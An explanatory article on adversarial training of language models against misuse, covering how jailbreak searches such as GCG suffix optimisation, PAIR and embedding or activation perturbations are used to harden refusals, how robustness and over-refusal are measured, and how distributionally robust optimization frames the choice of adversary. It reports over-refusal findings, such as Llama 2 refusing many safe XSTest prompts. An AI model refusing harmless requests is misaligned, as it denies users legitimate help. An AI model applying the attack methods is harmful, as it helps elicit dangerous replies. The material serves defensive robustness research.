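# Choosing the adversary class when adversarially training language models against misuse

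## Adversarial training against misuse and the choices that define an adversary

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more robust by repeatedly searching for inputs on which it currently fails and training it on them. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers. Developers of large language models now use it against misuse, so that a model that refuses a harmful request still refuses when someone disguises it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers use it on almost all state-of-the-art models, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it "standard but flawed", but says that developers' work on robustness has significantly increased the effort an attacker needs.

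No search for attacks can try everything, so whoever trains the model has to decide what the search may alter, what it looks for, how long it runs and which requests it starts from. Depending on these choices, a model can end up robust to one kind of attack but vulnerable to another.

### Misuse, refusals and jailbreaks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Developers can counter misuse by monitoring how the model is used, restricting access to it, or training it to refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse such requests. A jailbreak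 is an input that gets a model trained this way to comply with a harmful request.

*Jailbroken* (2023) offers two explanations, still used in the field, for why a model that refuses a plain request might answer a disguised one. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train the same model to be helpful and to be safe, and a prompt can set those goals against each other. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand many requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point to models that withstand elaborately optimized attacks but fail on a translation or a simple rewording of the same request.

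A third, more mechanical explanation is that a model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, and measured the probability that two models without safety training assigned to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens for both refusals and harmful replies. Even a model without safety training therefore tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

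That matters because training on a token the model already expects changes the model little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token distribution (the direction and size of the change that training would make) stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how fast the model's raw output scores can change. Training on whole refusals therefore mainly changes how a reply opens. The measured probabilities were nearer 0.5 than 1, so they treat the theorem as an idealization of what they observed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) draws a compatible conclusion from a wider literature, that fine-tuning largely suppresses harmful capabilities and does not remove them. If a capability is still there, training on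 more refusals of plain requests will do little to block routes to it that the developer has not thought of, so it makes sense to search for those routes.

### The min-max objective

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) start from the standard form of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

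Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the output gets worse. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ the adversary can make. The inner maximization finds the change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data $D$.

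For misuse, each training example has three parts: a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The adversary searches for the change that makes the harmful reply most probable:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The developer then minimizes the average of

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away loss}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility loss}}$$

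where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. Strictly speaking this is no longer a single min-max problem, since the adversary cares only about $\hat y$ while the developer also cares about $y$ and about benign requests. People use the name anyway.

### One training step

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), for example, introduced R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a target string that opens a compliant reply. At each step, R2D2 draws eight prompts from the pool and runs the inner search, which edits each prompt over five rounds to make the current model more likely to produce the target string.

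In the outer update that follows, the toward loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal on the inputs that the search has just produced, and the away loss lowers the probability of the target string on those same inputs. A third term trains the model on ordinary conversations. The update changes the model, so the next search runs against a slightly different one. Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 such steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, and replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the prompts varied. Searching from scratch would have taken about 20 minutes per prompt. Keeping a persistent pool saves time because the search can improve each prompt a little whenever its turn comes, which works out at roughly 22 times over the run.

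The method collapses without the benign term or a substitute for it, because a model that refuses every input scores almost perfectly on the toward and away losses. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this by using a benign dataset in one of their two algorithms and penalizing departures from the original model's behavior in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues tried both approaches and found that penalizing changes to the model's predictions for benign text generally worked better than further training on that text.

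Even the exact form of the away loss is unsettled. The loss $\log p$ has no lower bound, so the optimizer can keep reducing it by making the harmful reply less probable, long after the reply has stopped being a danger. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs. R2D2 uses $-\log(1-p)$, which flattens out as $p$ approaches zero, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried this, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Hu and colleagues later dropped the cut-offs and reported better robustness.

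### What the search can change

A language model first turns each token of text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Successive layers then compute further vectors, called activations. In the usual architecture, every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

An adversary can intervene at any of these points, but some are much harder to search than others. Tokens are hard because they are discrete and the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. GCG, the search method used in R2D2, uses gradients to propose promising token swaps and then tests them. Vectors are easier because they vary continuously. The gradient gives, for every coordinate, the direction that makes the harmful reply more probable, so the search repeatedly takes small steps in that direction. If a step carries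 the vector beyond the permitted distance, the search moves it back to the boundary. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

A latent perturbation is any change to a model's embeddings or activations. Someone typing into a chat window cannot make one, and the altered vectors usually correspond to no text at all. Training against latent perturbations is useful only to the extent that resistance to them carries over to real prompts.

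### The four parts of an adversary class

A model's adversary class is the set of attacks it trains against, and four choices define it. One is the search space, which is what the adversary may change: the prompt's text, its embeddings or the model's activations. Another is the aim, which is what the adversary tries to achieve. A fixed-target attack maximizes the probability of one prewritten reply, as R2D2's search does. A property-targeted attack accepts any reply with a given property, usually that a judge (a model that scores replies) rates it as harmful. An untargeted attack only makes the refusal less likely, without specifying what should replace it.

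The budget limits the size of the perturbation, the length of a suffix or the number of search steps. Xhonneux and colleagues, for instance, allowed ten search steps and capped each embedding's shift at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. The seed requests are the harmful requests from which the search begins. They are easy to overlook, but a search that starts only from questions about malware will probably not reveal how the model handles fraud.

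"Latent" and "targeted" describe separate choices about the adversary, as the table shows, though writers often treat the terms as if they belonged together or were opposites.

| Search space | One reply written in advance | No reply written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | R2D2, from Mazeika and colleagues | PAIR, in which an attacker model revises the prompt and a judge scores the replies |
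| Embeddings | The attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues | Lowering the refusal's probability, an option that Xhonneux and colleagues left for later work |
| Activations | Targeted latent training, from Sheshadri and colleagues | Untargeted latent training, from earlier work by Casper and colleagues |

The bottom row allows a fairly clean comparison because the search space stays fixed while the aim changes. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this comparison and found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others, so the aim has an effect of its own. In most published comparisons, the two methods differ in search space, budget and loss at once, and the result is attributed to the difference named in the title. A common way to describe all four parts together is to treat an adversary class as a set of possible data distributions,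 known in distributionally robust optimization as an ambiguity set.

### How misuse differs from image classification

Much of this method comes from computer vision, where the limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$ had a clear justification. An imperceptible change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog, so the label $y$ stays correct for $x+\delta$, and it is reasonable to require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within the permitted distance. Training it this way makes the classifier smoother.

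In adversarial training against misuse, the adversary has no label to preserve. Hu and colleagues describe prompts as triggers, and the goal is that the model never gives the harmful reply, whichever prompt elicits it. Mazeika and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that adversarial training here restricts a model's possible outputs. The adversary may write a prompt from scratch and need not keep its meaning. The budget then becomes mostly a practical setting, and Hu and colleagues set the permitted distance to infinity and limited only the number of search steps.

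In vision, keeping perturbations small ensured that $y$ was still the right answer. Misuse training drops that constraint, and nobody checks what a heavily perturbed request now means, but the toward loss still trains the model to refuse it. If some of those perturbed inputs resemble harmless requests, the model is learning to refuse those too. This is an inference from the form of the objective, but it would help explain why over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, accompanies this kind of training.

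The principle that a harmful reply is wrong whatever produced it also has exceptions. For example, code that encrypts files is useful to both security engineers and extortionists. Mazeika and colleagues call such cases dual-intent behaviors and filtered them out of their benchmark, so it omits ambiguous cases that occur in practice. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that people disagree about what is harmful and that no simple distance between texts captures it. A classifier's errors can be found by comparing two labels, but a person or another model has to read a language model's reply to judge whether it is an error.

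### Measuring robustness and helpfulness

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged harmful. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one behavior $b$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_i$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 otherwise. Small decisions move this number. With the cruder judges of earlier work, which matched strings of text, changing only the length of the replies could shift it by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixes the length at 512 tokens, and it counts a clear attempt at the behavior as a success even if, say, the code has errors, so as to keep a model's safety apart from its competence.

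Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or incoherent replies, of no use to an attacker. Their StrongREJECT score, which comes with 313 test prompts in six categories of harm, is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

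The judge sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and rates specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and rates 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. Hu and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. The rubric is still used, for example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). An attack success rate based on it measures something slightly different from *HarmBench*'s, so the two would not belong in one ranking even if neither judge made errors.

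An attack success rate also depends on the attack. On an unmodified Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues measured a 39% success rate for GCG, but for every behavior they tested, at least one of their five attacks succeeded. They therefore also report a worst-case rate, which counts a behavior as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

None of this would expose a model that refuses everything, so evaluations also measure clean performance, meaning how well the model serves ordinary requests when nobody attacks it. Over-refusal needs separate tests. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand, contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger,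 Kirk and colleagues attribute these refusals to excessive sensitivity to particular words.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *OR-Bench* that XSTest has become too easy, since newer models answer nearly all of it. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and kept those that a majority of three judge models considered safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that accept everything. Because the hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused, refusal rates on it are useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of how often a typical user is refused. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on toxic and safe prompts was 0.89.

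XSTest still shows differences between models after adversarial training, even if it may be easy for other models. When Hu and colleagues applied Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-based method to Llama3-8B, the model's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 66% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only went from 63.8% to 63.7%.

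## An adversary class as a set of possible data distributions

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss over a single data distribution, the one its training examples came from. An attacker who disguises requests changes that distribution, and the developer cannot know in advance how. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the branch of mathematics that deals with this situation. It describes exactly what adversarial training achieves under ideal conditions, which makes it easier to see what is lost when those conditions don't hold for language models.

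### The worst distribution in a set

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define DRO as choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a given set. When the decision is a model's parameters $\theta$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a training example and $\ell_\theta(z)$ is the model's loss on it. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions is the ambiguity set.

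DRO lies between two older approaches. Stochastic programming optimizes the average outcome under a single distribution. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and optimizes for the worst single outcome, which can make it too cautious to be useful. DRO optimizes the average outcome under the worst distribution in a set, called the ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by those two numbers includes many implausible ones. Newer ambiguity sets usually contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution, such as the training data. This distance is called the radius. When it is zero, the set contains only the training data, and DRO is the same as ordinary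 training.

Most parts of an adversary class describe the set of distributions. The seed requests are the reference distribution at the center of the set. The search space determines what can change and how to measure the distance between two prompts, and the budget is the radius. The aim is instead the quantity that the adversary maximizes when choosing a distribution from the set. DRO assumes that this quantity is the training loss.

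### Moving prompts and reweighting them

There are two common ways to measure the distance between distributions, and they lead to very different adversaries. The Wasserstein distance treats probability as mass and measures how far the mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Each $\pi$ is a transport plan specifying how much probability mass moves from each example $z$ in $P$ to each example $z'$ in $Q$. The distance between examples is $d$. A larger $p$ penalizes long moves more heavily. When $p=\infty$, only the longest move counts, so $Q$ is within distance $r$ of $P$ if some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass farther than $r$.

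An f-divergence compares the weights that two distributions give to the same examples:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, not the model. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance $d$ does not appear, so an f-divergence ignores whether two prompts are similar. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) brings both kinds of set into one framework by treating an f-divergence as a transport problem in which examples cannot move and only their weights can change. Some f-divergences stay finite even when a distribution puts mass outside the original data. With a large enough radius, the set then includes distributions that put all their mass wherever the loss is highest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite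 for any distribution with mass outside the original data, and "reweighting" below means a set that excludes such distributions.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the training data consists of two prompts with equal weight, and the adversary can turn each into two variants:

| | Loss on the original | Loss on the near variant | Loss on the far variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
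| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The plain average is (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.15. An adversary who can move each prompt to its far variant raises the average to (1.1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.75. An adversary who can only reweight the original prompts does best by putting all the weight on prompt A, which gives 0.2, the most that reweighting can reach at any radius.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) makes the same point in general terms. A Wasserstein set includes distributions over examples absent from the training data, so it offers some robustness to unseen data, while f-divergences suit problems in which the possible examples are fixed. A Wasserstein set is therefore the more natural model of jailbreaks, since the developer mostly worries about prompts that nobody has collected yet.

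Unlike the $W_\infty$ adversary, reweighting can change the share of mass on each prompt. No matter how the $W_\infty$ adversary moves prompts A and B, half of the mass stays on versions of A and half on versions of B. If the developer added all four variants to the training data, reweighting could put all the mass on the worst one and reach 1.1. Reweighting is therefore more useful once the hard examples are already in the data.

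### Adversarial training as a special case

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that adversarial training is DRO with a particular ambiguity set. For any fixed model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{d(z,z')\le r}\ell_\theta(z')\Big]\;=\;\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

The left side is the quantity the developer minimizes in the min-max objective, with $r$ as the limit on each perturbation. The right side is the worst expected loss over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the data.

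In the first half of the proof, we replace every example with its worst version within distance $r$. This gives a distribution in which no mass has moved farther than $r$, so it belongs to the set on the right. The right side is therefore at least as large as the left.

For the other half, take any distribution $Q$ in the set. Some transport plan turns $P$ into $Q$ by moving the mass at each example only to points within $r$ of it. The loss at each of those points is at most the maximum that appears in the left side for that example, so averaging over the plan shows that $Q$'s expected loss is at most the left side. In the example, $Q$ may split prompt A's half of the mass among the losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 in any proportions, but no split gives a higher expected loss than putting it all on 1.1.

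An adversary should not be able to raise the loss just by swapping the reply that goes with a request. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, prevent this by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, and prove the equality for that case. An infinite distance between different replies would likewise keep the refusal and the harmful reply fixed while the prompt changes. Infinite distances can also describe a restricted search space. For example, if every edit to the request itself has infinite distance but adding a suffix does not, the set contains only suffix attacks.

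The theorem needs only mild conditions on the loss. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extend it to a much wider class that includes practically any loss a developer would write down. They also show that when the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning it has no sudden drops at its limits, an adversary gains nothing by perturbing an example at random instead of always perturbing it the same way. Language models should satisfy these conditions, because there are only finitely many text prompts up to a given length and the loss usually varies continuously with the embeddings. The loss can jump in models that route tokens to different expert subnetworks, but Pydi and Jog's wider class covers those cases.

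For finite $p$ the equality becomes an inequality. The DRO adversary is stronger because it has one budget for the whole dataset and can leave some examples alone to move others farther. Staib and Jegelka tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST, with an overall budget of 0.1. As they raised $p$ from 2 to 7, the distances moved by individual images became more tightly clustered around 0.1, as the theory predicts.

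However, against a standard iterated attack that perturbs each image separately, the model trained on that same attack had the lowest error, not the model trained against the stronger adversary. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their DRO algorithm may have stopped short of the optimum, or that the model gave up some robustness on individual images to cope with the pooled budget. Training with a larger ambiguity set therefore does not always give more robustness against the attack a developer expects.

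### Charging for perturbations instead of limiting them

The equality says what adversarial training is aiming for, but it makes the inner maximization no easier. Sinha and colleagues make it easier by replacing the limit on perturbations with a price. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of changing example $z_0$ into $z$, such as the squared distance between them, and let $\gamma$ be the price per unit of cost. They train on

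$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell_\theta(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

in place of the ordinary loss. At each step their algorithm draws an example, uses gradient ascent to find a perturbation that nearly maximizes the expression in braces, and updates the model on the perturbed example. A perturbation is worthwhile only while the extra loss exceeds its price, so a high $\gamma$ means a weak adversary. García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, interpret a price of this kind as the reciprocal of a budget.

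The penalty can remove the local peaks where gradient ascent can get stuck. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$, the cost is sufficiently curved, and $\gamma$ is greater than $L$, then the expression in braces has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time.

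In return, the developer gets a certificate. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for every model and every $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once,

$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P_n}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)\big]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

$P$ is the population from which the developer drew the $n$ training examples $\hat P_n$, and $W_c(P,Q)$ is the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$. The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as $n$ grows. The bound is tightest when $\rho$ equals the average cost of the perturbations the search made to the training data.

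In the example, suppose the near variants cost 1 and the far variants cost 2, and set $\gamma=0.25$. Moving prompt A to its far variant yields 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the near variant and 0.2 for the original. Prompt B stays unchanged, because its variants yield 0.05 and −0.1, compared with 0.1 for the original. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, and the average cost is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The certificate is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 = 0.6, so no perturbation of these two prompts with an average cost of 1 or less can raise the average loss above 0.6.

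This certifies an average loss, not the safety of any particular prompt. The certificate of 0.6 is valid even though one variant of prompt A has a loss of 1.1, and an attacker who needs only one harmful reply would use that variant. The loss is also only a proxy for harm, so a bound on it does not directly bound the attack success rate. Sinha and colleagues warn that the allowance for sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses. Their guarantees also cover only small perturbations. With larger budgets, the method is a heuristic like the other methods, and on MNIST it did worse than them against strong attacks.

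The developer also cannot easily choose a penalty $\gamma$ that corresponds to a given budget. In the example, no prompt moves if $\gamma$ is above 0.45. Just below 0.45, prompt A moves all the way to its far variant, and the average cost jumps from 0 to 1. If the adversary moves each prompt as a whole, no penalty produces an average cost of 0.5. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some budget but not for the one the developer had in mind. The paper keeps the budget and uses the model's gradients to estimate how fast the worst-case loss grows with the radius. This estimate is accurate when the radius is small.

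### Where language models depart from the theory

The experiments above used image classifiers. Training a language model against misuse violates the theory's assumptions in at least four ways. The consequences below are mostly inferences from the form of the training objectives, since these theorems do not address language models directly.

The equality assumes that the adversary maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes. The away loss meets this condition because it rises with the probability that the search maximizes. The equality also holds if the developer uses another function that never falls as that probability rises, such as R2D2's, because the same perturbation maximizes it.

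With the toward loss, however, the search can miss the worst case, because the input that makes the harmful reply most probable may not be the one that makes the refusal least probable. Suppose the losses in the example are toward losses and prompt A's near variant best elicits the harmful reply. The search then selects that variant for training, with a loss of 0.5, and passes over the variant with a loss of 1.1. The loss on the perturbed prompts is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because those prompts form a distribution in the ambiguity set.

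Using different losses for the attack and the training can be justified, and Bai and colleagues do it deliberately. Their attack uses a loss that ignores images the classifier already gets wrong, which leaves the budget for the rest. But that loss is flat on the misclassified images, which matter most for training, so they train on another. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) studies a separate question for classifiers with two classes, which is whether minimizing a convenient loss under attack also minimizes the error that matters. The gap between the two is even wider for language models, where the error that matters is a harmful reply in any wording but the loss measures the probability of one reply written in advance.

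A search with the right objective can still miss the maximum. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a common component that is not smooth. No known method therefore finds it efficiently in every case. They also show that, for smooth losses and a large enough penalty on perturbations, an approximate search adds only an error proportional to how far it falls short of the maximum, though further training does not remove that error. There is no comparable guarantee for a search over discrete text.

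The developer again gets only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the search stops at the near variants, it finds an average loss of (0.5 + 0.3)/2, or 0.4, when the true worst case is 0.75. A falling loss during adversarial training might mean that the model has become more robust or that the search has stopped finding its weaknesses. The certificate also fails, because it requires the true maximum, which an incomplete search underestimates.

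Some developers, such as Hu and colleagues, limit only the number of search steps. This limit still implies a radius for the ambiguity set if each step has a maximum length $\tau$, because $n$ steps cannot carry the search farther than $n\tau$. Weigand and colleagues use this fact in their analysis of iterated attacks. However, the search follows only one path, so it may not examine everything within that radius.

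The theorem also applies to latent perturbations, which change embeddings or activations, but it then covers distributions of vectors, and many of those vectors correspond to no prompt. An exact worst case over the set bounds the loss on a real attack, perhaps loosely, if the set contains the vectors that the attack produces, and otherwise provides no bound. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in the related problem of defending an image classifier against subtly altered training data, where a defender who assumes too large a budget gets a loose bound and one who assumes too small a budget gets none.

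A set of latent perturbations may contain vectors that no text could produce, yet leave out an ordinary rewording that changes many tokens or adds new ones. Guarding against the impossible vectors is conservative, and how much of a drawback this is depends on the set's radius.

Activations also depend on the model, so when training changes the layers below the perturbed one, the unperturbed activations shift, and so does the center of the ambiguity set. The equality still holds for the model at each step, because it applies to a fixed model. But DRO requires minimizing the worst case over one fixed set of distributions, which the training run as a whole no longer does.

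The last departure is the utility loss, which is a plain average added to the worst case. Bai and colleagues' objective for images also adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a worst-case term, which they weight six times as heavily. Such a sum still equals the worst case over a single $W_\infty$ set if we combine the harmful and benign requests into one reference distribution, in proportions that match the weights of the two terms, and give every change to a benign request an infinite transport cost, so that only the harmful requests can move.

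This form of the objective sets the radius around benign requests to zero, so the adversary cannot change them. Training on it guards against disguised versions of harmful requests but not against wrongly refusing unusual versions of harmless ones, such as XSTest's safe prompts. A developer could also let the adversary perturb benign requests to find ones that the model wrongly refuses, but it would be hard to check that the perturbed requests are still harmless.

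## How large the set should be and what a larger one costs

Training against too small an ambiguity set leaves out attacks that people will later use, while too large a set makes the model guard against prompts that nobody will write and may make it serve ordinary users worse. Researchers call this loss conservatism. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that some measure it by the size of the set and others by how pessimistic its worst case is. In many standard sets, the worst distribution puts all its mass on a few points even when the true distribution is spread out, so DRO often prepares for something unlikely to happen.

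### A worked example on size

Suppose a model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses any prompt at or above a threshold. Four harmful prompts score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and five benign ones score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An adversary can lower a harmful prompt's score by up to $r$ by rewording it. The lowest possible harmful score is then $6-r$, so this is the highest threshold that catches every harmful prompt. The table shows what happens when the developer trains for one value of $r$ and real attackers can achieve a different one.

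| $r$ in training | Threshold | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered if attackers lower scores by 1 | ... by 3 | ... by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers can lower scores by only 1, a model trained with $r=3$ refuses two more benign prompts than one trained with $r=1$ and stops no additional attacks. A model trained with $r=5$ stops every attacker in the table, but only because it refuses everything.

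The best $r$ depends on how far attackers can go, which the developer does not know, and on how much worse a harmful reply is than a needless refusal. Suppose attackers are equally likely to reach 1 or 3. If one harmful reply is as bad as ten refusals, the expected losses for the four rows are 20, 11, 3 and 5, so $r=3$ is best. If a harmful reply is only as bad as one refusal, the expected losses are 2, 2, 3 and 5, so $r=0$ and $r=1$ tie for best.

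### Choosing a radius from data

Statisticians often make the radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. The worst case over the set is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability. This takes a large radius when the data has many dimensions. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a radius that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, when $d$ is large enough. Halving the radius then takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions, and the embedding of a single token typically has thousands of dimensions. The radius cannot shrink faster than this in general, because $N$ points cannot come close to every part of a $d$-dimensional space.

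Real data often varies in far fewer directions than it has coordinates, which helps somewhat. But *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that a radius fixed in advance also doesn't account for how difficult the particular dataset is. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) makes the more basic objection that this way of choosing a radius ignores the loss, so the set has to be large enough to cover differences between distributions that don't affect the decision.

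For each radius, they instead collect every decision that is optimal for at least one distribution in the set. They then choose the smallest radius at which this collection contains the truly best decision with the desired probability. For a squared-distance transport cost, the resulting Wasserstein radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of dimension. This result relies on the loss being convex in the model's parameters. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is only suggestive for language models. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes a similar result for sets based on a divergence, where a ball can still give the statistical guarantee even if it has little or no chance of containing the true distribution.

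*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) simulated an investor who divides money among ten assets after seeing 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns, with 200 runs for each. As the set's radius grew, the portfolio did better on new data up to a critical radius and then did worse. The worst-case value also became a more reliable bound as the radius grew. Near the critical radius it was already valid in almost every run, so increasing the radius further reduced performance and added hardly any reliability.

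With a very large radius, the investor ignored the data and split the money equally among the ten assets, much as a model might refuse every prompt. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in a purchasing problem, where the largest radius includes every possible distribution and the fully protective decision always meets the reliability target.

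In the portfolio experiment, the best radius shrank roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, while the theoretical rate for ten assets is $N^{-1/10}$. Going from 30 samples to 3,000 would cut the radius to 10% of its size at the observed rate, but only to 63% at the theoretical rate. The paper concludes that the theoretical rate is "too pessimistic in practice".

In practice, people often train with several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also allows for treating the radius simply as a design choice between robustness and conservatism. Blanchet and colleagues caution that common forms of cross-validation can fail to find the right decision even with unlimited data. Misuse raises a more serious difficulty, because the held-out data contains only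 attacks that somebody has already collected. The radius that does best on those attacks may be too small for a new kind of attack.

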